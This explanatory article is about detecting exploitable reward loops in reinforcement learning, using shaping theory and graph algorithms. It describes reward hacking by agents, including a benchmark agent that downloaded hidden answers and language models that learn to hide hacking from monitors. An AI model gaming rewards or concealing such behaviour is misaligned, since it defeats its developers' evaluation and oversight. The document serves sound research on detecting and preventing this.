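# Checking reward specifications for exploitable loops before training

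## What checking a reward before training means

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total. A designer chooses the rule that produces the reward, usually as a stand-in for what the designer wants. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its reward without doing the intended work. One common form is the loop, in which the agent repeats a short cycle of actions that yields a little reward each time, instead of finishing the task. In the racing game CoastRunners, for example, a boat circled to collect power-ups and ignored the course.

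Developers can look for a fault in a reward by training an agent and watching what it does, or by analysing the reward before training any agent on it. The reward may be a formula, code or a network. How much the analysis can guarantee depends on its inputs and on what counts as a fault.

### A robot that earns a point for dirt

The standard example comes from a footnote in *Artificial Intelligence*, where Russell and Norvig (1995) warned that if a cleaning agent's score is the amount of dirt it cleans up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt every morning and clean it up again. A version small enough to calculate with has one piece of dirt and three states: the dirt is on the floor, the dirt is in the robot's bin, or the robot is permanently docked with the dirt in its bin.

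| State | Action | Next state | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor | pick up | bin | 1 | 1 |
| floor | wait | floor | 0 | 0 |
| bin | drop | floor | 0 | 0 |
| bin | wait | bin | 0 | 1 |
| bin | dock | docked | 0 | 1 |
| docked | wait | docked | 0 | 1 |

The table defines a complete Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states (all 1 here, since every action works) and rewards. The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number after each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and a stochastic policy picks at random with fixed probabilities. The discount factor, γ, is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The second step's reward is multiplied by γ, the third step's by γ², and so on. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards over a run.

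The table has a column for each of two reward functions. Training uses the proxy reward, here a point for each pickup. The true reward would express what the designer wants, here a point for every step that ends with a clean floor. With γ = 0.9, a robot that picks up the dirt and docks gets a proxy return of 1, while one that juggles the dirt, picking it up and dropping it forever, gets 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. Docking has the higher true return, 10 compared with about 5.26 for juggling, but an agent that maximises the proxy will juggle.

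Developers usually can't train on the true reward because nobody can compute it. Russell and Norvig remarked that the cleanliness of a floor is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), a paper on language models, describes the true reward as "often unavailable".

### Positive loops and exploitable loops

A positive loop is a sequence of steps that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward. Picking up and dropping the dirt is one, with a gain of 1 per lap. Suppose instead that the reward were 0.9 for a pickup and −1 for a drop, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The drop comes one step later, so it counts as 0.9 × −1, and the lap's total is zero. This reward is an instance of potential-based shaping, which adds extra reward equal to γ times a score for the new state minus the score for the old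 one. Wiewiora (2003) notes that with shaping of this kind, no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the extra reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common overstatement of this point by noting that single steps may give a positive reward, and only the discounted total gives the agent no reason to repeat the cycle.

Whether a positive loop does harm depends on what else the agent could earn. A loop of L steps with a discounted gain of v per lap is worth v/(1 − γᴸ) if the agent repeats it forever, so small gains can add up. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example in which an agent shuttles between two neighbouring cells of a grid, turning round at each end, and only the steps that bring it nearer the goal count. A lap takes six steps and gains at most about 0.118, but repeating it forever with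 γ = 0.99 is worth about 2.0.

If the dirt robot also gets a bonus of b points for docking, docking returns 1 + γb, while juggling still returns 1/(1 − γ²). Docking therefore returns more when b exceeds γ/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9 that threshold is about 4.74, so a bonus of 5 is enough. The loop is still positive, but repeating it returns less than docking. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 49.7, so a bonus of 5 is far too small. An exploitable loop is a positive loop that is worth more to repeat than completing the intended task, so changing the discount factor can create one even if the reward stays the same.

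Some tasks are also meant to repeat. The same robot might patrol between a hall and a kitchen, earning one point for each arrival in the kitchen and nothing for the walk back. This loop again has two steps, a gain of 1 per lap and a value of 5.26 at γ = 0.9, but here the robot is supposed to repeat it forever. Nothing in the states, actions or numbers distinguishes this loop from the one with the dirt, because the difference lies in what the designer wanted.

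### What a static check reads

A static check analyzes the reward without training a policy. Some static checks examine only the reward. For the dirt robot, such a check would find that picking up dirt earns reward and dropping it carries no penalty, so doing both yields a net gain. This kind of check is easy to run because it requires no knowledge of the building or the hardware, but it may also find loops that no robot could perform. For example, the robot can't repeat the loop if its bin locks shut and the dirt can't come out.

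Other checks use the reward together with a model of the environment, which lists the possible moves and their probabilities. These checks can rule out the loop through the locked bin. Their results are only as good as the model, though, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is for a model to be good enough. The paper calls two environment models exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the first model ranks one policy higher and the second ranks the other higher. Such a pair exists in any set of policies that leaves room for small variations in every direction, unless the two models rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equal.

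They also bound the size of the error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability for each move. By their formula, if the two models rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, the gap in return between those policies cannot exceed about 0.8 under both models at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10. At γ = 0.99, the bound is about 50, and the largest possible return is 100. So over long horizons, a check that relies on a slightly wrong model can be badly wrong about which behaviour earns more reward.

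To tell the dirt robot from the patrol robot, a check needs both the reward and a statement of intent. The statement can be, for example, a logical formula, a second reward function, a list of forbidden outcomes, or a reward machine, which is a finite automaton that reads events from the environment and outputs a reward on each transition. "The robot should end up in its dock" would be enough for the dirt robot if someone turned it into a form that a program can test. A check may also use an environment model.

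A check can report a fault that does not exist, which is a false alarm, or fail to report a real one, which is a missed fault. Reporting the loop through the locked bin is a false alarm, and so is reporting the patrol round, which happens if the check treats every positive loop as a mistake. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and might disable its own vision so that it finds none. A search for loops would miss this fault because the robot needs only a single act to exploit the reward.

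*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives one measurement of how many faults a check can miss. It introduces a static analysis for the test environments in which language-model agents earn scores, and compares the analysis's findings with exploits that human reviewers had confirmed in recorded runs. Using only the files that define a task, the analysis recovered between 77% and 100% of the exploit chains, depending on the benchmark, so it missed nearly a quarter on the worst of the three.

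In the same study, one task left its hidden answers accessible over the network. One agent downloaded and copied them, while another solved the problem from the files it was supposed to use, and both received full marks. The honest run does not make a warning about this task a false alarm, because the warning concerns what the task permits. To determine whether a particular agent took the shortcut, Zheng and colleagues gather separate evidence while the agent works.

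That second kind of evidence comes from monitoring. A monitor watches a policy as it learns or acts, so it can only catch faults the policy has already found, but it catches them in the form they actually take. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* shows the typical pattern on two reasoning tasks, where training accuracy climbs steeply while accuracy on a separate test stagnates or fluctuates. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) point out in *SimHack* that if the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward, the model may learn to hide its hacking.

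Their own method is a borderline case. It predicts, before a training run starts, the step at which at least half of the model's attempts will be hacks, and its median prediction was off by 11.3% on eight unseen training set-ups. But it is not a static check, because it relies on a simulator fitted to ten earlier training runs with a smaller model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also relies on training, since it holds a learned reward fixed and trains a "Hacker" policy to search it for weaknesses.

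### Why no check covers every policy

Ideally a check would miss nothing, and its approval would mean that no amount of optimising the proxy could make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this wish into a definition. Fix an environment and a set of policies, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair of reward functions is hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ with

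J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is unhackable with respect to a true reward if raising the expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return. Two policies can still have the same expected proxy return and different expected true returns.

Their example is another cleaning robot, with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean, each worth 1 on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), although their true values are 1 and 2 respectively. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot only decides which rooms to clean. Small changes in the true values can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth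 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic plus the bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

The safe proxies are no longer safe if the robot can act randomly. In the earlier example, the rooms have equal value and the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom. A policy that cleans the attic on half of all days and does nothing on the others has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. A policy that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The first policy has the higher proxy return but the lower true return, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair.

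Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.) The reason is geometric. Each policy has an expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each of these visit counts by its reward and adding the results gives the expected return. We can therefore picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as a direction in which return increases. If two reward functions point in different directions, then from any policy with room to move on all sides, some small step increases the return on one and decreases it on the other. The same problem arises if we consider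 only policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly deterministic, since those sets still contain policies with room on all sides.

The result changes for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies of a finite MDP, because there are gaps between its points. If we gradually turn the true reward towards its negative, we reach a first point where two policies that used to differ in value become equal, and no pair has yet changed order. The reward at that point is unhackable with respect to the original but not equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues stated this for any finite set with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts. Bhamidipaty and colleagues corrected this slightly by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. Two policies are therefore too few, since a second reward function can only rank them the same way, the opposite way, or equal.

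*Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse's plain-language summary of the paper, explains that the construction amounts to a slight perturbation of the true reward and is "unlikely to be very helpful in practice". A designer who could write down such a perturbation would have little need for a proxy.

Skalse and colleagues fairly call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a dishwashing reward as hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though no agent would find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking, and cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead propose a threshold, under which hacking has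 occurred when the policy that is best for a reasonable proxy does worse on the true reward than some reference policy. Positive guarantees are possible under this weaker standard, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one for the rewards that its method repairs.

The theorem still means that no static check can certify a proxy against all stochastic policies, unless the proxy is the true reward in another form or gives every policy the same return. Any other proxy misranks some pair of policies. A check can, however, settle conclusively whether a reward has one particular fault. For the dirt robot at γ = 0.9 with a docking bonus of 5, a few lines of arithmetic prove that no policy, stochastic or deterministic, can get a higher return by repeating the loop than by docking. The same reward is nevertheless hackable. It gives 5.26 for juggling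 and 1 for standing still with the dirt in the bin, although standing still keeps the floor clean throughout, for a true return of 10. A check for exploitable loops should pass this reward, even though an agent that never discovers the dock will still learn to juggle.

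## The bicycle that rode in circles: loops in shaping rewards

A robot can learn from a docking bonus only after it has reached the dock at least once, and in a large environment that may take a very long time. Designers therefore often add small rewards for progress. This is called shaping, a term from animal training. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of a trainer teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, and so on.

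Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used shaping rewards to train an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they wrote (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). A bicycle riding in a circle heads towards a distant goal for about half of each lap and away from it for the rest. Because the agent lost no reward while riding away, each lap was a loop with positive total reward.

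In Parr's version of the story, a bonus for balancing outweighs the reward for arriving. That would be a separate fault, since the agent could collect such a bonus by riding anywhere. Parr's other example, a soccer robot with a bonus for getting the ball, is closer to the original. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it again and again, and never tries to score.

### A chain of four states

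In slides on the 1999 paper that solved this problem, Klassen reduces the bicycle to a chain of four states leading to a goal, without discounting. Each step forward or back gives a reward of −1, except the step from the fourth state into the goal, which gives 100 and ends the run. The designer can leave this reward unchanged, add 3 for each forward step between the four states, or assign potentials to the states.

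| Shaping | Step forward | Step back | Forward and back | First state to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| +3 for each forward step | 2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Potentials 0, 3, 6, 9 | 2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the simple bonus, a forward-and-back lap earns 2 − 1 = +1. After 107 laps, the agent has earned more than it would by riding to the goal, so it does best to postpone the goal for as long as it can. With discounting, the outcome depends on γ, as it did for the dirt robot. Looping forever from the first state is worth (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.99 this is about 51, less than the 103 for riding straight to the goal. At γ = 0.999, the loop is worth about 501 and the ride about 106.

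The last row uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four states and 9 for the goal. The extra reward for a step is the new state's potential minus the old one's, so going back loses the 3 points that going forward gained. The lap now earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before shaping. Shaping still encourages the first step forward, which earns 2 instead of losing 1. The straight ride earns 106 with either kind of shaping, so a designer who only adds up the rewards along the intended route will not notice the difference.

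### The 1999 theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that this repair, potential-based shaping, works in general. With Φ(s) for the potential of state s, the shaping reward for a step from s to s′ by action a is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem has two directions:

- If F has this form, adding it to any task reward, under any transition probabilities, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.
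- If F does not have this form, there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. (This is the wording of the course notes *Inverse RL*.)

The first direction follows from a sum in which almost everything cancels. Along a run s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted shaping rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

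Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount, so they cancel. If γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded, and the run never ends, then the first term on the right shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. This is also true when moves are random, because the identity holds for each run and therefore for the average. All policies keep their ranking, which makes the shaped reward one of the few proxies that are unhackable over all stochastic policies.

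The proof holds even if Φ is a poor guide. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this, since a model's estimate of how close a state is to the goal may be wrong. Φ may even change during training, as long as the agent loses the same amount on leaving a state as it gained on arriving there. Parr notes that a bad Φ can still slow learning and send the agent exploring in the wrong places, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that the speed of learning depends on the choice of Φ.

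Runs that end need one more condition, because the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) can depend on where and when they end. The standard convention, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* takes from Grześ (2017), is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. The chain can have a potential of 9 at its goal only because it has no discounting and a single ending. Suppose the bicycle could also fall over at the first state, for the usual penalty of 1, and the designer gave the fallen state a potential of 120. Falling over would then earn 119 without any loop, more than the 106 for reaching the goal.

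The second direction establishes only that any other form of shaping reward will go wrong in at least one environment, which may be one constructed for the proof. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, point out that the original proof requires a complete transition graph, in which any action might lead from any state to any other. A real bicycle doesn't meet this requirement, because it can't cross the field in one step. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* therefore call this direction a "partial converse". They also trace the first direction to a similar result by Porteus in 1975.

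### Testing every cycle without listing them

Without discounting, the theorem's condition is that the shaping rewards around every cycle add up to zero. Even a modest graph can have too many cycles to list, but a program can instead work out the potentials from some of the transitions and check them against the rest.

1. Make a node for each state and an arrow for each possible transition, and label the arrow with its shaping reward. Merge all terminal states into one node. If two actions cause the same transition but earn different shaping rewards, the test fails at once.
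2. Give any one state a potential of 0. Then choose a spanning tree, which is a set of arrows that connects all the states without closing a cycle, ignoring the arrows' directions.
3. Work outwards from the first state along the tree. Add the label when following an arrow forwards, and subtract it when following one backwards. This gives every state a potential.
4. For each remaining arrow, from s to s′, compare the label with Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

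If every arrow is consistent, the shaping is potential-based and the program has recovered a potential for it. If an arrow is inconsistent, it forms a cycle with the tree path between its ends, and the size of the mismatch is the amount by which the shaping rewards around that cycle fail to cancel. The running time grows linearly with the number of states and transitions.

In the bicycle chain, the forward arrows form the tree. With the simple bonus, they give potentials of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 9. The test then checks the three backward arrows, each of which is labelled 0 when it should be −3. The difference of 3 is the shaping reward for going forward and back once, and subtracting step costs of 2 leaves a net gain of 1. The test also detects the bonus for falling over, because the merged terminal node has a potential of 9 from the path through the goal, but the arrow for falling is labelled 120.

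Comparing each step only with its reverse would miss some loops. Imagine six rooms in a ring, with +1 for each step clockwise and −1 for each step anticlockwise. Every forward-and-back pair cancels, but a full clockwise lap earns 6. The tree gives the rooms potentials from 0 to 5, so the arrow that closes the ring should have a label of −5, but its label is 1.

The tree ignores direction, so the cycle it exposes may include a step that the agent can only take the other way. In the simplest case, two routes between the same states earn different shaping rewards. If the agent can get from every state to every other, a disagreement always means that the shaping rewards around some cycle it can follow don't sum to zero, because it can return from any one-way step by another route. That sum may also be negative. For example, a penalty of 1 on every step fails the test but gives the agent no reason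 to go in circles.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves the same equivalence for human comparisons between pairs of items. Each comparison has a signed strength, and a consistent set of scores exists exactly when the strengths around every cycle add up to zero. In the proof, each item's score is the sum of the strengths along a path to a reference item. If two paths gave different scores, going out along one and back along the other would form a cycle whose strengths don't add up to zero.

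*ViStep-RL* (2026), which trains visual agents on long tasks, applies the idea to a reward for progress. The reward for each step depends on a progress score, between 0 and 1, measured before and after the step. The paper calls the reward loop-neutral if it totals zero over every sequence of scores that ends where it started, and proves that this holds exactly when the reward is h(new score) − h(old score) for some function h. The proof sets h(x) to the reward for going from 0 to x, which amounts to using a star centred on 0 as the tree. A reward equal to the current score is not loop-neutral, because it fails on the shortest possible loop, a single step that leaves the score unchanged. An agent that stays at 0.5 earns another 0.5 at every step.

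### Gradient and curl with discounting

When γ is below 1, the tree test as described can miss a real loop or flag a reward that has none. Parr mentions that people sometimes leave the discount out of the shaping formula. Take the first two states of the chain, with potentials 0 and 3, at γ = 0.9. Without the discount in the formula, the step forward earns 3 and the step back earns −3, so the reward passes the test. But the second step's reward is multiplied by 0.9, so the lap is worth 3 − 2.7 = 0.3. With the discount in the formula, the steps earn 2.7 and −3. The discounted lap is then worth 2.7 − 2.7 = 0, as it was when the dirt robot's reward was potential-based, but the undiscounted test finds a total of −0.3 and wrongly flags the reward.

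Even with correct shaping, a discounted lap can have a nonzero value. By the telescoping sum, a lap of L steps from state s is worth (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive whenever the potential is negative. Negative potentials are common because minus the distance to the goal is a natural choice. At γ = 0.9, a two-step lap from a state with potential −3 earns 0.57. The agent still has no reason to loop, because its discounted shaping rewards from that state total 3 whether it loops forever, stands still forever or rides to a goal with potential zero.

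So with discounting, we need to check whether all infinite runs from the same state earn the same shaping return. Jenner and colleagues call a reward function with this property conservative. The word comes from physics, where the energy needed to move through a conservative force field depends only on the start and end points. Jenner and colleagues also call γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) the gradient of Φ, and the discounted return of a run a line integral.

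They prove that the conservative rewards are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials. Telescoping shows that every such gradient is conservative. For the converse, they define Φ(s) as minus the return of any infinite run from s, which is well defined because all such runs have the same return. A run that first steps to s′ then gives Φ(s) = −F(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′), which rearranges to the shaping formula F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

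An appendix to the paper constructs a potential step by step, and the same construction gives a tree test for discounted rewards. The first state's potential can no longer be chosen freely, because adding a constant c to every potential changes every shaping reward by (γ − 1)c. If the first state has a transition to itself with shaping reward r, its potential must be r/(γ − 1). For an arrow from s to s′ with label F, the program then sets Φ(s′) = (F + Φ(s))/γ, and it compares each remaining label with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A terminal state is a convenient place to start. If it is modelled as a state that leads to itself for no reward, its potential is 0, which matches Grześ's convention.

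The curl is a more local test. It takes two paths of two steps each, with the same start and end, and subtracts the discounted reward of one from that of the other. Jenner and colleagues call such a pair a diamond. Potential-based shaping has zero curl on every diamond. Conversely, a reward with zero curl on every diamond is potential-based shaping if any two steps out of a state can lead to a common state one step later. This condition fails when two separate one-way corridors, each three steps long, lead from the same hall to the same exit. No diamond compares the corridors, so the curl is zero even if one corridor gives much more reward than the other. The tree test finds the difference because the two corridors together form a cycle.

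This framework also allows a stronger version of the 1999 theorem. A designer may know which transitions are impossible without knowing the probabilities of the others, for example in a grid where the positions of the walls are uncertain. Jenner and colleagues call a shaping reward optimality-preserving if it leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every task reward and all transition probabilities that respect this knowledge. Every conservative reward is optimality-preserving. The converse holds if the graph has "distinguishing actions", meaning that whenever two states can follow a given state, two different actions can lead to them. To prove the converse, they take two runs with different shaping returns and pick transition probabilities that let the agent choose between them. If the task reward is zero, every policy is optimal before shaping, but afterwards the run with the higher shaping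 return is better.

Without distinguishing actions, a bonus can leave the optimal policy unchanged even if it is not conservative. Suppose every ride begins with a gust of wind that pushes the bicycle left or right, and the agent has only one action available at that moment. A bonus of 5 for going left is not conservative, but it cannot change the optimal policy because the agent has no control over the direction.

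### When shaping fails the test but does no harm

A designer usually has one environment and one task in mind, and a reward that fails the test may still be harmless there. If the undiscounted chain has a penalty of 5 for each step back instead of the forward bonus, a forward-and-back lap has a shaping total of −5. The reward fails the test, but the penalty does no harm because the best policy never steps back. The original bonus of 3 is also harmless in the chain at γ = 0.99, where riding to the goal is worth about twice as much as looping.

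*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, a wider class than potential-based shaping. But checking whether a change belongs to that class means finding out which actions are optimal, which is easy for four states and much harder for a bicycle with its many angles and speeds.

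Harmless shaping can also become harmful when the task changes. Suppose the bicycle starts at the third state, and the first state holds a parcel worth 5 points that the agent can collect once. Fetching it takes two steps back and two forward, for a net gain of 1, so the best policy is to make the detour. The shaping penalty of 5 for each step back turns that gain into a loss of 9, so the best policy is to leave the parcel. Potential-based shaping would have been safe for both tasks, so a designer who expects to reuse a shaping reward has good reason to insist that it be potential-based.

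Another result from Jenner and colleagues helps diagnose a failure. Every reward function on a finite graph splits in exactly one way into a potential-based part and a remainder whose "divergence" is zero. With equal weights and no discounting, this means that the remainders on the arrows leaving each state have the same total as those on the arrows entering it. This split leaves the smallest remainder that any potential can, measured by the sum of squares. The bicycle's bonus of 3 forward and 0 back splits into a potential-based part of 1.5 forward and −1.5 back, which guides the bicycle to the goal, and a remainder of 1.5 for every step in either direction, which rewards it for moving at all.

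Language models now write shaping rewards too, and these rewards don't have to take the potential form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that the rewards in its own experiments do not, since they lack the discount correction and can include penalties for stagnation. The paper treats bonuses that repeat at every step as the more direct problem, because they can encourage the agent to delay the ending. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot build up in this way, but it can still change which route the agent prefers. If the state records whether the agent has collected the bonus, the tree test would flag it as well, because a route through the milestone and a route around it would reach the same ending with different totals.

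Other researchers have tried to allow more kinds of bonus without giving up the guarantee. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews several attempts, including a method for converting shaping rewards into potential-based ones. Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can alter the optimal policy. Their alternative reduces the shaping reward during training until it has no influence at the end. A check of such a reward has to include the schedule of reductions, since a loop that increases total reward early in training may no longer do so by the end.

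These tests apply only to the shaping term. A task reward should fail them, because a reward that passes gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another. The designer therefore has to decide which part of the reward defines the task before running the tests. Correct shaping cannot remove a loop in that part. If the dirt robot had a potential-based bonus as well as its point for each pickup, the returns for juggling and docking would change by the same amount, and without a docking bonus, juggling would still earn more.

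## The CoastRunners boat: when repeating a loop pays more than finishing

CoastRunners, a computer game about a boat race, had a loop in the task reward itself. Most people try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. OpenAI used the game in an internal benchmark, assuming the score would reflect how well an agent raced (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016).

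The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) attributed the result to faulty reward shaping, explaining that the reward for hitting targets changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. That explanation fits if finishing the race earns the task reward and hitting targets earns an additional one. But in OpenAI's experiment the score was the whole reward, so there was no separate shaping term to test. A checker would have had to compare the return from circling with the return from racing.

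### The loop against the finish

Suppose that a lap of the loop takes k steps and pays r at its end, and that a reward arriving t steps from now counts γᵗ times its value. (The earlier examples used one factor of γ fewer, which would change both sides of the comparison equally.) The first lap is then worth rγᵏ, so by the earlier formula for a repeated loop, looping forever is worth rγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). A finish that pays G and is T steps away is worth Gγᵀ. Looping forever is therefore worth more than finishing when

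rγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ) > Gγᵀ.

The agent could also do a few laps and then finish. If the finish is still T steps away after each lap, the value of such a plan is a weighted average of the two sides, so it can't exceed the larger one.

The following values use invented numbers: a lap of 20 steps pays 30, and a finish 100 steps away pays 1,000.

| Discount factor γ | Looping forever | Finishing |
|---|---|---|
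| 0.95 | 16.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.99 | 135 | 366 |
| 0.999 | 1,484 | 905 |

At γ = 0.95, the finish is so distant that it keeps less than 1% of its value, and the first lap alone is worth more. At γ = 0.999, the finish keeps 90% of its value, but so many later laps count that the loop is again worth more. Finishing is better only when γ is between about 0.965 and 0.998. The check therefore has to use the training run's discount factor. A designer who checks this reward at 0.99 but then trains at 0.999, or lowers γ to 0.95 to speed up learning, will get a boat that circles.

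In CoastRunners itself, racing earns points from targets along the route rather than from a single prize at the end, so the right-hand side becomes the discounted sum of those points.

Many environments stop each episode after a fixed number of steps, H, and add up the rewards without discounting. Looping for the whole episode then earns r times the number of complete laps, and finishing earns G if H is at least T. With the same numbers, looping starts to earn more than finishing when H reaches 680, which gives the boat time for 34 laps and a total reward of 1,020.

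Without discounting, though, looping first and then finishing can earn more than doing either alone. In 680 steps, the boat can do 29 laps, leave the loop with 100 steps left and complete the race as late as possible, earning 870 + 1,000 = 1,870. If the episode has at least 120 steps, there is always time for a rewarded lap before the finish. An agent that can't observe the time can't reliably follow this plan, so a check for fixed-length episodes needs to account for both the episode length and whether the agent can observe the time.

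### Finding a positive loop with Bellman–Ford

The inequality is useful only once someone has found the loop. A program can search for loops if the environment is small enough to write down and deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always has the same result. Here is an invented lagoon with five states and six moves.

| From | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| start | fork | 0 |
| fork | lagoon | 2 |
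| lagoon | fork | −1 |
| lagoon | pier | 1 |
| pier | fork | 0 |
| fork | finish | 10 |

The Bellman–Ford algorithm, from the 1950s, finds the routes with the lowest total weight through a network in which some moves may have negative weights. It also detects negative cycles, which are loops whose weights add up to less than zero. If the weight of each move is minus its reward, a negative cycle is a positive loop, meaning a loop whose rewards add up to more than zero.

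1. Record a cost of 0 for the start and infinity for every other state.
2. Go through all the moves. If the cost recorded for a move's origin plus the cost of the move is less than the cost recorded for its destination, lower the destination's cost and note which move lowered it.
3. Repeat step 2 until there have been n − 1 passes, where n is the number of states. A route that visits no state twice has at most n − 1 moves, so without a negative cycle every cost is now final.
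4. Make one more pass. If any cost still falls, there is a positive loop. Follow the noted moves backwards from that state until a state repeats.

For the lagoon, taking the moves in the order of the table and using each new cost at once gives these results:

| Pass | start | fork | lagoon | pier | finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −13 |
| 2 | 0 | −6 | −5 | −6 | −16 |
| 4 | 0 | −12 | −11 | −12 | −22 |
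| 5 | 0 | −15 | −14 | −15 | −25 |

Every cost except the start's is still falling on the fifth pass. Tracing back from the lagoon gives the fork, the pier and the lagoon again, so the loop runs from fork to lagoon to pier to fork and earns 3 per lap. The finish's cost also falls because the boat can always do another lap before finishing. With m moves, the running time is proportional to n × m.

### Finding the best loop with Karp's algorithm

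Bellman–Ford stops once it finds a positive loop, which may not be the one that matters most. The boat can also repeat a two-step loop between the fork and the lagoon, which earns 1 per lap. Karp (1978) gave an algorithm for finding the loop with the lowest average weight per step, and swapping minimum and maximum makes it find the loop with the highest average reward.

The algorithm first splits the graph into parts within which every state can reach every other, which takes time proportional to n + m. It then works on each part separately, with n now standing for the number of states in that part. It picks any starting state s and fills in a table of F_k(v), the highest total reward of any walk of exactly k moves from s to v. Each row follows from the one before: F_k(v) is the largest value of F_{k−1}(u) plus the reward for moving from u to v, over all states u with a move to v. The highest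 average reward of any loop is then

max over v of the min over k from 0 to n − 1 of (F_n(v) − F_k(v))/(n − k).

In the lagoon, only the fork, lagoon and pier can all reach one another, so n = 3. The table below starts from the fork and has a dash where no walk of that length exists.

| Moves | fork | lagoon | pier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | – | 2 | – |
| 2 | 1 | – | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | – |

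For the fork, the quotients are (3 − 0)/3 = 1 and (3 − 1)/1 = 2, so the smaller is 1. For the lagoon, the only quotient is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. The larger of these two results is 1, the average of the three-step loop.

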